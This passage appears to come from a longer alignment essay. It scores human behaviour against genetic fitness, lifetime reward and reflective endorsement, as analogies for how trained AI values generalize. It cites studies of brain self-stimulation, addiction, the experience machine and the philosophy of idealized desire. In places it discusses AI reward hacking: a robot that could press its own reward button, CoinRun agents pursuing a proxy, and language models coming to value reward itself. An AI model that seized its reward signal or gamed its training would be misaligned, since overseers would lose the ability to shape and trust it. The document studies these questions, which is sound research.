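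Another participant objects that relative frequency gives absurd results, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while spreading to all ten survivors would get a perfect score. This is a good reason not to use relative frequency to measure how well a species is doing, but it is no reason to doubt that selection would spread such a gene. Abundance is a reasonable measure of how well the human species is doing, and Cannell is right that it is doing remarkably well. But the two-gene example shows that abundance is the wrong measure of what selection favoured in our ancestors, and some critics add that Cannell chose abundance after seeing the result.

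Some of the remaining disagreement is only about the threshold for success. Byrnes agrees that people today do clearly better than a catastrophic failure to pass on their genes, but he calls that a very low bar. Another commenter guesses that the future will achieve about 1% of what it could by evolution's standard, and would call that a failure. Cannell wouldn't, arguing that we don't say someone with $100 billion has failed to get rich, even though the most anyone could own might be $100 trillion.

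### Trait function

Kaj Sotala, whose 2023 argument Byrnes also discusses, questions whether selection targets fitness at all. In his view, the target is the trait itself, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours that trait.

He explains this with a calculation about moths. A breeder who likes light-coloured moths owns 100 of various shades. Colour depends on one gene with two versions, or alleles, B1 for light and B2 for dark. She breeds all the moths with two copies of B1, three quarters of those with one copy of each, and half of those with two copies of B2. Each moth she selects contributes 100 gametes (egg or sperm cells) to the next generation.

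| Alleles | Moths | Moths that breed | B1 gametes | B2 gametes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1B2 | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2B2 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The original moths have 120 copies of B1 and 80 of B2. An allele's fitness is the number of copies it passes on for each copy it started with:

fitness of B1 = 5,400 / 120 = 45

fitness of B2 = 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

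B1's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder wanted light moths and never thought about fitness. The figures 45 and 32.5 only measure how much more her taste helped one allele than the other. Sotala sees natural selection in the same way, with birds and the weather in place of the breeder. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths survived better than light ones, and when the air cleared, the advantage reversed. So on his account, there was no single goal that the moths could have kept or abandoned.

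If the traits are the targets, we can score people by checking whether the traits still work, and Sotala thinks they mostly do. People still enjoy sex, want children and look after them. Sexual desire alone was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby dies without years of care, so selection also favoured wanting children and wanting to protect them. It favoured many other desires too, which compete with these for a person's time.

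Sotala's main evidence is that people limited their families long before modern contraception, depending on how hard children were to raise and how much they contributed. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them into their teens, tend to have fewer children than farmers and herders, who can put children to work early. Some groups limited their families by killing or abandoning children. The Aché, foragers in Paraguay, reportedly did this to about a fifth of their children, and researchers recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Sotala concludes that people evolved a mechanism for weighing children against other things, and that it also produces small families in modern cities, where children are expensive and earn nothing. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them.

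A sceptical reader suspected that the Ayoreo figure was unusual, and numbers from a few small societies can't establish how most ancestral people behaved. The broader pattern, that foragers have smaller families than farmers, is stronger evidence. It shows that family size responded to circumstances well before the pill, but not that the response is still good for fitness, and the Swedish data suggest that it isn't.

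Trait function can also be too easy a test, because any behaviour can be scored as a success. If a woman has three children, we can say her parental drive works, and if she has none, we can say another inherited drive outweighed it. The score is informative only if someone states in advance how the balance between drives should change with conditions. For instance, one could predict that couples will have more children when the cost of raising a child falls, then look for places where the cost fell and births did not rise.

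Critics raise two further objections. The first is that the moth breeder is a poor model of nature. She could have picked her favourite colour at random, but in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction explain why selection favoured dark moths in one century and light moths in another, so they are a better candidate for the target than any colour.

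The other objection is that shifting targets do not set evolution apart from reinforcement learning. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against other versions of itself may at first win games and earn reward with a simple trick, then lose with the same moves once its opponents learn to defend against them. Training now favours different moves, yet it would be natural to describe the program as training to win throughout. Sotala answers that victory remains the goal in Go, whereas selection can reverse itself completely. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can kill their competitors, but once all their neighbours have the antidote, the toxin is a waste of energy, and selection favours bacteria that stop making it. When most bacteria have lost both the toxin and the antidote, making the toxin becomes an advantage again.

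But the bacteria example doesn't refute the comparison with Go. In every phase of the bacteria's cycle, the variant that leaves more copies of itself becomes more common, just as training strengthens the moves that win. The critics are right that fitness is the constant in both of Sotala's examples. His stronger point is that the Go program can detect a win and learn to steer towards it, while people acquired a mixture of desires, some closely tied to reproduction and others, like the wish to make art, only loosely.

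Sotala accepts that an inherited desire may persist after it has stopped leading to descendants. He rejects only the stronger claim that modern behaviour has nothing to do with what selection favoured. Byrnes agrees that the old drives are still there, but thinks this leaves out how strange modern lives would look to someone who had known only the Africa of 100,000 years ago.

### Why people do not pursue fitness itself

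Evolutionary psychologists had separated inherited traits from the pursuit of fitness decades earlier. According to a comment on Soares's essay, biologists before the 1980s often modelled animals and humans as if they were trying to maximize fitness. The models were useful for studying how animals find food or choose mates, though few researchers believed that brains literally contained such a goal. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced this picture with one of many specialized adaptations, each responding to something that was statistically linked to fitness, such as food, mates, territory or kin. Donald Symons similarly argued that counting people's children is a poor way to find out what their minds evolved to do.

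*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* illustrates this view with the sense of taste. Human taste buds are adapted to a world of apples, roast rabbit and frequent near-starvation, but people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising. People choose sweets without calculating what would have helped their ancestors reproduce.

This describes what people have instead of a desire for fitness, but it doesn't explain why selection never added that desire once humans could reason about distant goals. Pope argues that selection had no opportunity to, because it can act only on differences between individuals. No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so nobody was more inclined than anyone else to value it.

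Learning within a lifetime couldn't have supplied the desire either. Turner reasons that if reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about fitness can never come to value it. The genome couldn't easily have provided the concept at birth, because it would have had to build in a working knowledge of DNA and heredity, which early humans couldn't check against anything they saw. Pope compares selection's task to landing a plane at a particular airport by adjusting only the shape of its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

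The argument is convincing for the exact concept of genetic fitness but weaker for similar concepts. Ancestral people could think about how many children and grandchildren they had, or how powerful their family was. A person who cared only about having many grandchildren would probably have more of them than someone who also cared about comfort, status and interesting conversation. If a missing concept were the only obstacle, selection should have produced many people like her.

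Two other obstacles may help explain why it didn't. Grandchildren arrive decades after the decisions that led to them, too late for a reward to strengthen those decisions. Explicit planning also takes effort and goes wrong easily, so for most of human evolution a hungry person probably did better with a simple liking for ripe fruit than with a calculation about descendants.

Cannell thinks that some people did pursue fitness, or something close enough to it. He cites the old nobility's concern with bloodlines and the biblical command to "be fruitful and multiply", and he considers it pedantic to demand that a Sumerian farmer know a term from twentieth-century biology. Pope can accept these examples because they involve goals that ancestral people could think about. He expects people to value such goals more than fitness itself, and they do. Many people want children, some want a large family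 or an heir, and very few want to donate sperm to make their genes more common.

### What each measure settles

Neither side needs to give up any facts to accept the following verdicts.

| Measure | What is settled | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Relative frequency | Most people pass up available ways to spread their genes, and very few have that as a goal. | How much fitness they lose, and whether selection will eventually favour people who want more children |
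| Abundance | Humans vastly outnumber the other great apes, and falling birth rates will not change this for centuries. | Where to set the threshold for success, and whether descendants without DNA would count |
| Trait function | The main inherited drives, including sexual desire and care for children, still operate. | Whether people still weigh these drives against one another as their ancestors did |

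## Scoring human behaviour against reward received during life

The reward a woman has received during her life is harder to measure than the number of children she has had, because no instrument can count it. The word "reward" could also refer to a chemical signal in her brain, the pleasure she feels, or the built-in signals for things like food, pain and company. These tend to rise together when a hungry person eats, but in addiction and direct brain stimulation some can rise without the others.

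### What counts as reward

The most studied candidate involves dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to send signals. Many neuroscientists think that certain dopamine neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. The usual formula is:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the error, r is the reward that has just arrived, and V is the total reward the learner expects from a given situation onwards. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a woman expects 10 units of reward from her morning coffee, gets 10, and expects nothing further. Her error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. If she later expects 2 units from a vending machine coffee and gets 6, her error is 4. Treating the error as the reward would therefore imply that the vending machine coffee was more rewarding than the morning one.

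Neuroscientists also disagree about whether this theory of dopamine is right. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But they expect the field either to improve the theory significantly or to abandon it. One problem is that dopamine also seems to be involved in learning about things that bring no reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value for the animals.

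New evidence also supports the theory. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that a Harvard laboratory traced the calculation in mice to a loop of two types of neuron, which worked even in untrained animals. The result does not rule out a rival theory that dopamine signals whether one event caused another. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, says in the same article that it is still unclear how the brain determines what a reward is worth. Until someone finds out, researchers cannot read r directly from a dopamine recording.

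Felt pleasure is closer to the everyday meaning of reward. But Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that dopamine produces "wanting", the pull of a reward, and not "liking", the pleasure of having it. On their theory, drugs make some people's dopamine systems lastingly oversensitive, so they want the drug more without liking it more. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes a theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls that connects wanting and liking more closely. On this theory, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and this explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels on getting it.

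The built-in signals fit this baseline best, because they train the brain whether or not a person notices any pleasure. They are also the hardest to measure, since nobody has a complete list of them. The choice of definition can reverse a score:

| Situation | Dopamine prediction error | Felt pleasure | Built-in signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hungry man eats a familiar meal | Near zero | High | High |
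| A smoker sees a packet of cigarettes that she craves but no longer enjoys | High | Low | Low |
| A laser stimulates a mouse's dopamine neurons | High, because the laser imitates one | Unknown | None from food, warmth or company |

If the smoker quits, she gives up a lot of reward by the dopamine measure and very little by the pleasure measure. Most of the experiments below deliver or record dopamine, so they test whether animals pursue that signal. They provide less evidence about whether animals pursue reward in the other two senses.

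### The maximizing and continuity readings

Pope rejected the maximizing reading in 2022, when he wrote that humans are misaligned with maximizing reward. He meant that when conditions change, people often predictably fail to get the most reward available because they keep acting on values they learned before the change, as the continuity reading predicts.

He gives the example of a button that provides the most reward possible but has terrible side effects, such as killing a member of the user's family. He expects most people to refuse to press it. The wish to avoid the punishment of grief and guilt wouldn't explain a refusal by someone who understands the button, because a button that maximized reward would also prevent those feelings. Someone who understands this and still refuses is not maximizing her future reward. She may be refusing because the idea feels horrible now, but that is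 a different explanation, since a plan can feel horrible in advance and be very rewarding afterwards.

To support continuity under Pope's definition, researchers have to show that a person refused reward because of an older value. A man who passes up reward because he misunderstood the instructions is a counterexample to the maximizing reading, but his case is not evidence for or against continuity.

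### Turner's argument

Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and Turner argues that those thoughts don't have to be about reward. Someone who goes out for pizza after work may have been thinking that it would be fun to see her friends, or that the pizza shop was nearby. If she wasn't thinking about reward, there was no thought about reward to strengthen, so she becomes more likely to meet her friends for pizza without coming to value reward itself.

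The outcome depends on what she was thinking. If she had thought "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", her brain would have strengthened that thought too, and enough repetitions could turn her into someone who pursues reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that some people are like this, but denies that learning from reward must produce them.

Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot works out what the button does and could press it itself. Its training has strengthened decisions that lead to tidy rooms, and this also shapes whether it presses the button. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press again and less likely to tidy, so a robot that aims at tidy rooms has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner tentatively suggests that people rarely choose *wireheading*, the direct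 triggering of their own reward signal, for a similar reason. They already care about other things, such as dogs, and would stop looking after them if they wireheaded.

Turner argues that the theorems guaranteeing that a learner will end up with the most rewarding behaviour rest on assumptions that don't hold in real life. A learner that satisfied them would eventually cross the world for cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough, whereas a real person can choose never to try it. Training also favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward as much as pursuing reward itself, as the CoinRun agents showed when they learned to go right. This answers the objection that training should produce learners that want reward because it favours whatever gets the most reward.

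One weakness of the argument, at least for humans, is that people think about pleasure. Children learn early that some things feel good. When an adult thinks "chocolate will cheer me up" and it does, the reward strengthens a thought about her own pleasure. Turner himself guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He made a similar concession about AI in 2025, saying he had not realized three years earlier that a language model, which learns from human text before any reward training, might already have thoughts about reward that the training could strengthen.

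Planning is another difficulty. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a critic points out that some programs maximize reward directly, by searching possible futures for the one with the most reward. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, does this, but his argument was mainly about simpler algorithms that don't plan this way. People do plan, but they can judge a plan by what it does for their children or their dog, without estimating the reward it will bring. Turner's argument therefore shows that creatures trained by reward can fail to pursue it, but we can only learn how often this happens by observing them.

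### Animals that stimulate their own brains

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a lever that sent a small electric current into their brains. Their paper, *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area and Other Regions of Rat Brain*, describes a rat that stimulated itself more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. This is what we would expect if animals act to maximize reward, but the rat had few other activities available.

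Researchers can make a mouse's dopamine neurons respond to light, then let the mouse switch on a laser that activates them. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice readily learned to press a lever for the laser and, unlike mice working for food, didn't slow down as they got more. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each stimulation, the mice changed their pressing rate to match. This suggests that they were keeping the stimulation at a preferred rate rather than getting as much as possible.

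Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, gave mice a choice between a natural reward and an artificial one. The mice, which were not short of food, first learned that one lever produced a drop of tasty fat solution and another produced either laser stimulation or cocaine. Then both levers came out at once, and pressing either one made both retract. The laser stimulation was either short (2 bursts) or long (30 bursts).

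| Artificial reward | Mice | Mostly chose fat | No clear preference | Mostly chose the artificial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stimulation | 68 | 27 | 28 | 13 |
| Long stimulation | 27 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Cocaine | 49 | 22 | 0 | 27 |
| Long stimulation with a risk of electric shock | 27 | 18 | 0 | 9 |

If reward means the dopamine an animal gets on delivery, the top row is strong evidence against the maximizing reading. In trained mice, the short stimulation released much more dopamine than the fat did, yet twice as many mice preferred the fat. The amount of dopamine on delivery did not predict which reward a mouse would choose, but the dopamine response to the cue beforehand did. Mice that preferred the fat had a larger response to the cue for fat.

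The next row gives some support to the maximizing reading, because most mice chose the laser stimulation once it lasted long enough. Pascoli and colleagues also gave another 29 mice at least 500 further trials over a month, but this extra practice did not shift the mice towards the laser, and those with no clear preference moved slightly towards the fat. This result contradicts the prediction of an influential theory of addiction that the laser should become steadily more attractive, because it keeps producing the dopamine signal of a pleasant surprise.

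In the shock experiment, all 27 mice preferred the long stimulation until it carried a risk of a mild shock to the feet, and then two thirds switched to fat. In a related test without fat, 124 mice could stimulate themselves but got a shock with every third stimulation; 52 persevered and 72 largely gave up. In a comparable experiment with cocaine, reported in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, 8 mice resisted punishment and 27 did not.

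Giving up is not clear evidence against the maximizing reading, nor is persevering clear evidence for it, because pain is also one of the built-in signals. A mouse that stops when the shocks begin may be getting the best available balance of reward and pain, and so may a mouse that hardly feels the shocks and carries on. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, found evidence that mice differ in their response to shocks. In a test that demanded more and more work for each stimulation, mice that tolerated shocks gave up at about the same point as the others. But neurons in a part of their midbrain involved in defence responded less to the shock. When the researchers suppressed those neurons in mice that had given up, the mice became more willing to accept shocks. Perseverance in these animals may therefore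 partly reflect a weak response to danger. The two groups had also behaved differently towards the laser during training, so their history with it may matter too.

### Electrodes, drugs and imaginary machines

A few people have been able to stimulate their own brains through electrodes, as Olds and Milner's rats could. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman who had an electrode implanted to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she came to use the device all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. At times she begged relatives to keep it from her, then demanded it back. Doctors publish such cases because they are striking, so this one shows that a person can respond as the rats did, but not how many people would.

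Drugs provide far more data. James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler (1994), in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, used a national survey of about 8,000 Americans aged 15 to 54. They calculated how many of the people who had ever used a drug had become dependent on it at some point:

| Drug | Users who became dependent |
|---|---|
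| Tobacco | 32% |
| Heroin | 23% |
| Cocaine | 17% |
| Alcohol | 15% |
| Cannabis | 9% |

Most people who try even heroin or cocaine don't become dependent. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”* notes that regular use causes no serious concerns for the vast majority of recreational users. But the survey counted people who took cocaine once along with people who took it for years, and people can pursue a drug for its reward without becoming dependent. These figures also leave out the many people who could easily get a very rewarding drug but never try it, and their behaviour is a better test of whether humans maximize reward.

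Someone trying to maximize reward over a whole lifetime might also refuse cocaine, because it is expensive and illegal and can ruin a person's health. To test properly whether people maximize reward, we would need to offer them great pleasure without these drawbacks.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its users any experiences they like while they float in a tank, unaware that none of it is real. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) asked students whether they would connect to a version of this machine, and 84% said no. But people might refuse simply because they prefer whatever life they already have.

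Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, tested this by reversing the offer. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in the machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. That rose to 50% if their real life was that of a rich artist in Monaco, and 87% if they were really in a maximum-security prison. Weijers tried to remove the preference for a familiar life altogether by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent time both in the machine and outside it, and 55% recommended the machine.

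When students had no personal stake, about half recommended the more pleasant life, so the 84% who refused were not all expressing a deep commitment to reality. But the preference for a familiar life does not support the maximizing reading either, since a maximizer would take the more pleasant option whichever life she started from. People who want to keep their current friends and projects, real or simulated, behave as the continuity reading predicts. These are answers to strange hypothetical questions, mostly from students, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would do with a real machine.

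### Whether values last through large changes

Because people never stop learning from reward, the continuity reading makes its clearest predictions about the first months after their rewards change. It would count against this reading if people could still pursue what they used to care about but no longer wanted to, or if people with very different childhoods quickly came to want the same things.

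For example, researchers could follow 200 emigrants, half of whom grew up with a dog. If 60 of the dog owners and 20 of the others helped at an animal shelter in their first year abroad, the difference between the groups would have persisted after the move, whereas 30 in each group would mean it had not. The first result would not prove that rewarded experience caused the difference, because parents who keep dogs may also pass on genes that make their children fond of animals. Comparing adopted siblings, only some of whom grew up with the family's dog, would remove much of this problem.

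Existing studies are less precise tests of generalization. For *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley surveyed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders repeatedly over three years. People who ranked a value higher than others did at the start usually still did so at the end. But most participants' lives changed little in that time, so the study tested stability more than generalization. It also relied on self-reports, and people can keep saying they value generosity after they stop giving.

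Migration is a harder test of the continuity reading. In *Personal Values Before and After Migration*, Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues (2011) surveyed people of Finnish descent before they left Russia for Finland and again after they arrived. Their values shifted after the move, and a later follow-up found that the shift had partly reversed. The shift counts against a strict version of the reading, on which moving changes nothing. The partial reversal suggests that some of the change was a temporary reaction to moving.

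Lottery wins come close to a randomized experiment. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini et al., 2017) compared Swedish winners with players who had the same chance of winning. Winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1.1% of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned about 11,000 kronor less each year. Most winners kept working, but some may have done so because the prize was too small to live on, and the researchers did not measure whether winners still cared about the same people and causes.

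During the Vietnam War, heroin was cheap and easy for American soldiers to get, and many became addicted. Lee Robins and colleagues followed them after they came home and found, in *Vietnam Veterans Three Years after Vietnam*, that about half of the men who had been addicted there used heroin again, but only about one in eight became addicted again. This counts against the reading that people maximize reward, because these men knew how rewarding heroin was and many could still find it.

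It is also awkward for the continuity reading that heroin had rewarded these men many times, yet most of them lost the habit after returning home. One explanation is that they had learned to use heroin in a particular setting, with particular friends and fears, and that their older attachments to family and work were stronger once they returned. Pope and Turner's theory allows for this, since they think each learned influence is active mainly in situations like those that formed it. But the theory could also explain the habit continuing at home. To make a prediction, its supporters would have to say in advance which values depend on a setting and which a person will carry into a new one.

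No study closely matches the case Pope most wants to draw on, a dog lover who gains enormous power. He expects such a person to go on wanting a world with dogs in it, though he adds that many people would harm themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds. In reply to a related argument, a critic said that someone who had held absolute power all his life, and had learned to settle every conflict by destroying his opponents, would not be good to other people. That is probably true, but such a person would have learned his values while he was powerful, so his case doesn't show what would happen to someone who grew up with ordinary limits and then lost them.

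### How cultures drift towards reward

Byrnes agrees that individuals often refuse to chase reward. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he says he doesn't want to take cocaine right now, and that any theory of learning that predicts otherwise is wrong. But he thinks that cultures with enough time and technology often drift towards things that affect the brain's innate drives more strongly and directly. His examples include ice cream, television, video games, social media and fentanyl.

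Over several generations, a culture can move a long way towards stronger rewards even if every adult in it fits the continuity reading, because new generations replace older ones. A woman who grew up without video games may ignore them all her life. Her grandson starts playing them at five, and his love of them becomes part of the values he forms through his own rewarded experience. Neither has abandoned an old value for a stronger reward. Companies add to the effect by keeping the products that customers return to and dropping the rest.

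Byrnes thinks this drift has mostly not affected people's most cherished values so far, because current technology isn't very good at triggering the social instincts without real people. He worries that artificial companions will do it much better, and cites the company Character.AI's claim that it was handling 20,000 queries per second. If he is right, the drift could eventually affect friendship and love.

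He supports this with examples rather than a measurement, and there are counterexamples. Tobacco had the highest rate of dependence in the American survey, yet according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to below 12% in the early 2020s. Taxes, bans and health warnings all contributed. So a culture can turn away from a strong reward, though here it took decades and a great deal of evidence that smoking kills.

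### How far the evidence goes

People do not, in general, maximize the reward they receive during life, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Even mice often choose food over a larger burst of dopamine, and most people who try an addictive drug do not organize their lives around it. But direct and powerful rewards do come to dominate the behaviour of some individuals, and stronger rewards affect more of them. The endorsement baseline addresses whether those people approve of their habits.

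The evidence for the continuity reading is weaker, but it suggests that many values last at least a few years through changes such as a move to another country. It does not show that values stay fixed, or that rewarded experience rather than genes explains why they last. The claim that people would keep their values through greater changes, such as gaining sudden and nearly unlimited power or the ability to edit their own desires, is an extrapolation from much smaller changes.

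## Scoring human behaviour against what people would endorse on reflection

People can keep a value for decades, get plenty of reward from acting on it and still wish they didn't have it. Scores based on reflective endorsement, meaning what a person would approve of after careful thought, take that wish into account, unlike scores based on fitness or reward. Philosophers disagree about what "would approve" means, and two of their definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

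### Wanting to have a desire

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Harry Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes wanting to do something from wanting to have a desire. For example, a craving for a drug is a first-order desire, while the wish to be free of that craving is a second-order desire because it is about another desire.

Frankfurt compares three addicts. One wants not to act on his craving, but takes the drug against his will. Another is happy with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. If all three take the same doses, an observer who only counts doses cannot tell them apart.

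Wanting to have a desire is also different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug, to understand them better, but does not want to take it. A test of endorsement should measure which desire a person wants to act on.

This version relies only on a person's present attitudes, so researchers can ask about them in a survey. But Gary Watson objects in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just one more desire. Suppose a girl's parents teach her that ambition is sinful, and she comes to wish that she didn't want to be an engineer. It is far from clear that this wish reflects her values better than the ambition does. Asking whether she approves of the wish raises the same question about that approval.

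### Advice from a better-informed self

On other theories, as the philosopher Dale Dorsey describes them, a person's good depends on what she would desire with full information or full experience, rather than on what she desires now.

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation, and who would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. The test is what such an advisor would want for the actual person, which may differ from what he would want for himself. For example, an advisor who knew everything wouldn't need a library card, but might want Lonnie to have one.

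In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) doubts that any single advisor could know what all of a person's possible lives are like, because some lives depend on ignorance of the others. An Amish woman who has never heard of other ways to live has a different experience from one who remembers a career in the city, so an advisor who remembers both lives can't fully know the first from the inside. Sobel adds that the advisor might regard the ordinary person much as we would regard ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that that person would be better off dead.

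In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati (1995) asks why a person should care what a fully informed version of herself thinks. So much information would change her character, and she might have no reason to trust the person she became. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an imagined version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. This version would give up a world of happy puppies for machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns, and he can't explain to the ordinary Carlsmith what is good about them.

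These objections are weaker against modest versions of the test, where people can take in the missing information without becoming different people. Lonnie needs one fact about dehydration, and someone about to buy a flat-faced puppy needs to learn how badly the breed breathes.

### Extrapolating what people want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred has to choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows what Fred wants and where the diamond is would help him by giving him box B.

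Most wishes are harder to extrapolate than Fred's. Yudkowsky names three ways for the process to go wrong, each of which is a matter of degree:

- *Spread* is uncertainty about where the extrapolation leads.
- *Muddle* is conflict among the person's own wishes.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

Fred's case has almost none of these problems. The galaxy-sized Carlsmith is extremely distant from the actual Carlsmith. Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

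Carlsmith (2021) examines a family of views on which something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have the right attitude to it after some process of idealization. On these views, the process creates the correct answer instead of discovering it, so nobody can choose a process by checking which one gets the answer right.

He considers three ways to choose the process. The first is to find one that is best whatever the person thinks, and full information is his leading candidate. But someone could know all the facts and still not know how to settle a conflict between two things she values for their own sake. The second is to use whichever process she favours now, but then her present opinion about how to reflect can never be mistaken. The third is to use the process she would favour after idealization. This is circular, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting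 system to choose one using the best voting system.

Carlsmith concludes that no idealized self has automatic authority. He thinks such selves can still be useful advisors, but each person has to decide how far to follow them. A baseline of "reflective endorsement" for scoring human behaviour must therefore specify who reflects, from what starting point and by what process.

### Three judges of one governor

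Suppose Irena, a village schoolteacher who hates bullying, becomes governor of her province. An emergency law lets her imprison people without trial. In her first year she uses it once, against a smuggler, and loses sleep over it. By her tenth year she has locked up 200 critics, many of them journalists, and she approves of what she has done. She says she used to be naive about how easily order collapses.

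The schoolteacher would have been horrified by this future, so she would say Irena's values generalized badly, while the governor thinks they generalized well. Both are flawed judges, because the schoolteacher had never dealt with a riot and the governor has spent ten years listening to people whose jobs depend on pleasing her.

An idealized judge would know what the arrests achieved. If they prevented no violence, the governor might withdraw her approval on learning this, because she defended them as a way of keeping order. But if they prevented riots that would have killed dozens of people, the verdict depends on whether Irena learns this as a schoolteacher or as governor. The schoolteacher might accept the arrest of the few people who were planning violence and reject the rest. The governor, who now cares more about order than about a free press, might still approve of all 200 arrests.

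| Judge | If the arrests prevented nothing | If the arrests prevented deadly riots |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolteacher | Disapproves | Disapproves |
| Governor | Approves | Approves |
| Schoolteacher with all the facts | Disapproves | Approves of a few arrests |
| Governor with all the facts | Disapproves | Approves of all 200 |

Giving both judges the same facts lets an observer tell a factual mistake from a change in values. The informed judges agree in the left-hand column, so the observer can score Irena without deciding whose values have more authority, but they disagree in the right-hand column, so the observer has to pick a judge.

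### Reflection with several end points

A set of values is a stable end point if further reflection leaves it unchanged. There may be more than one such end point, so reflection may not lead to a single verdict even from a single starting point.

A toy model, with invented rules and numbers, shows how this could happen. Let *x* be the weight someone gives to loyalty when it conflicts with honesty, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Ana starts at 0.45 and Ben at 0.55. Under one possible rule, each round of reflection strengthens whichever value is already ahead:

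next *x* = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

Under another, each round corrects half of the remaining error, and the correct weight is 0.7:

next *x* = *x* + 0.5(0.7 − *x*)

| Rounds of reflection | Strengthening rule: Ana | Strengthening rule: Ben | Correcting rule: Ana | Correcting rule: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

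Under the strengthening rule, Ana and Ben start close together and end at opposite extremes, and each is satisfied with the result. An end point's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it. The strengthening rule has two basins that meet at 0.5, whereas the correcting rule has one that covers every starting point.

In a passage that Carlsmith quotes in a later essay, Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that reflection on values works like the correcting rule. He argues that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing comparable corrects a choice of goals. Several sets of goals could therefore survive reflection equally well.

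Carlsmith also borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then separate. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. If they took their views to extremes, utilitarians might want to fill the universe with pleasure, and believers with hymns. People who seem very alike can also diverge. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while some negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would prefer an empty universe.

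Some people's values refer to questions that reflection has not settled. In the comments on Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, points out that many people, himself included, value doing what is right. Professional philosophers still disagree about what that is, so someone with this value could endorse almost any conduct, depending on how the disagreement is resolved.

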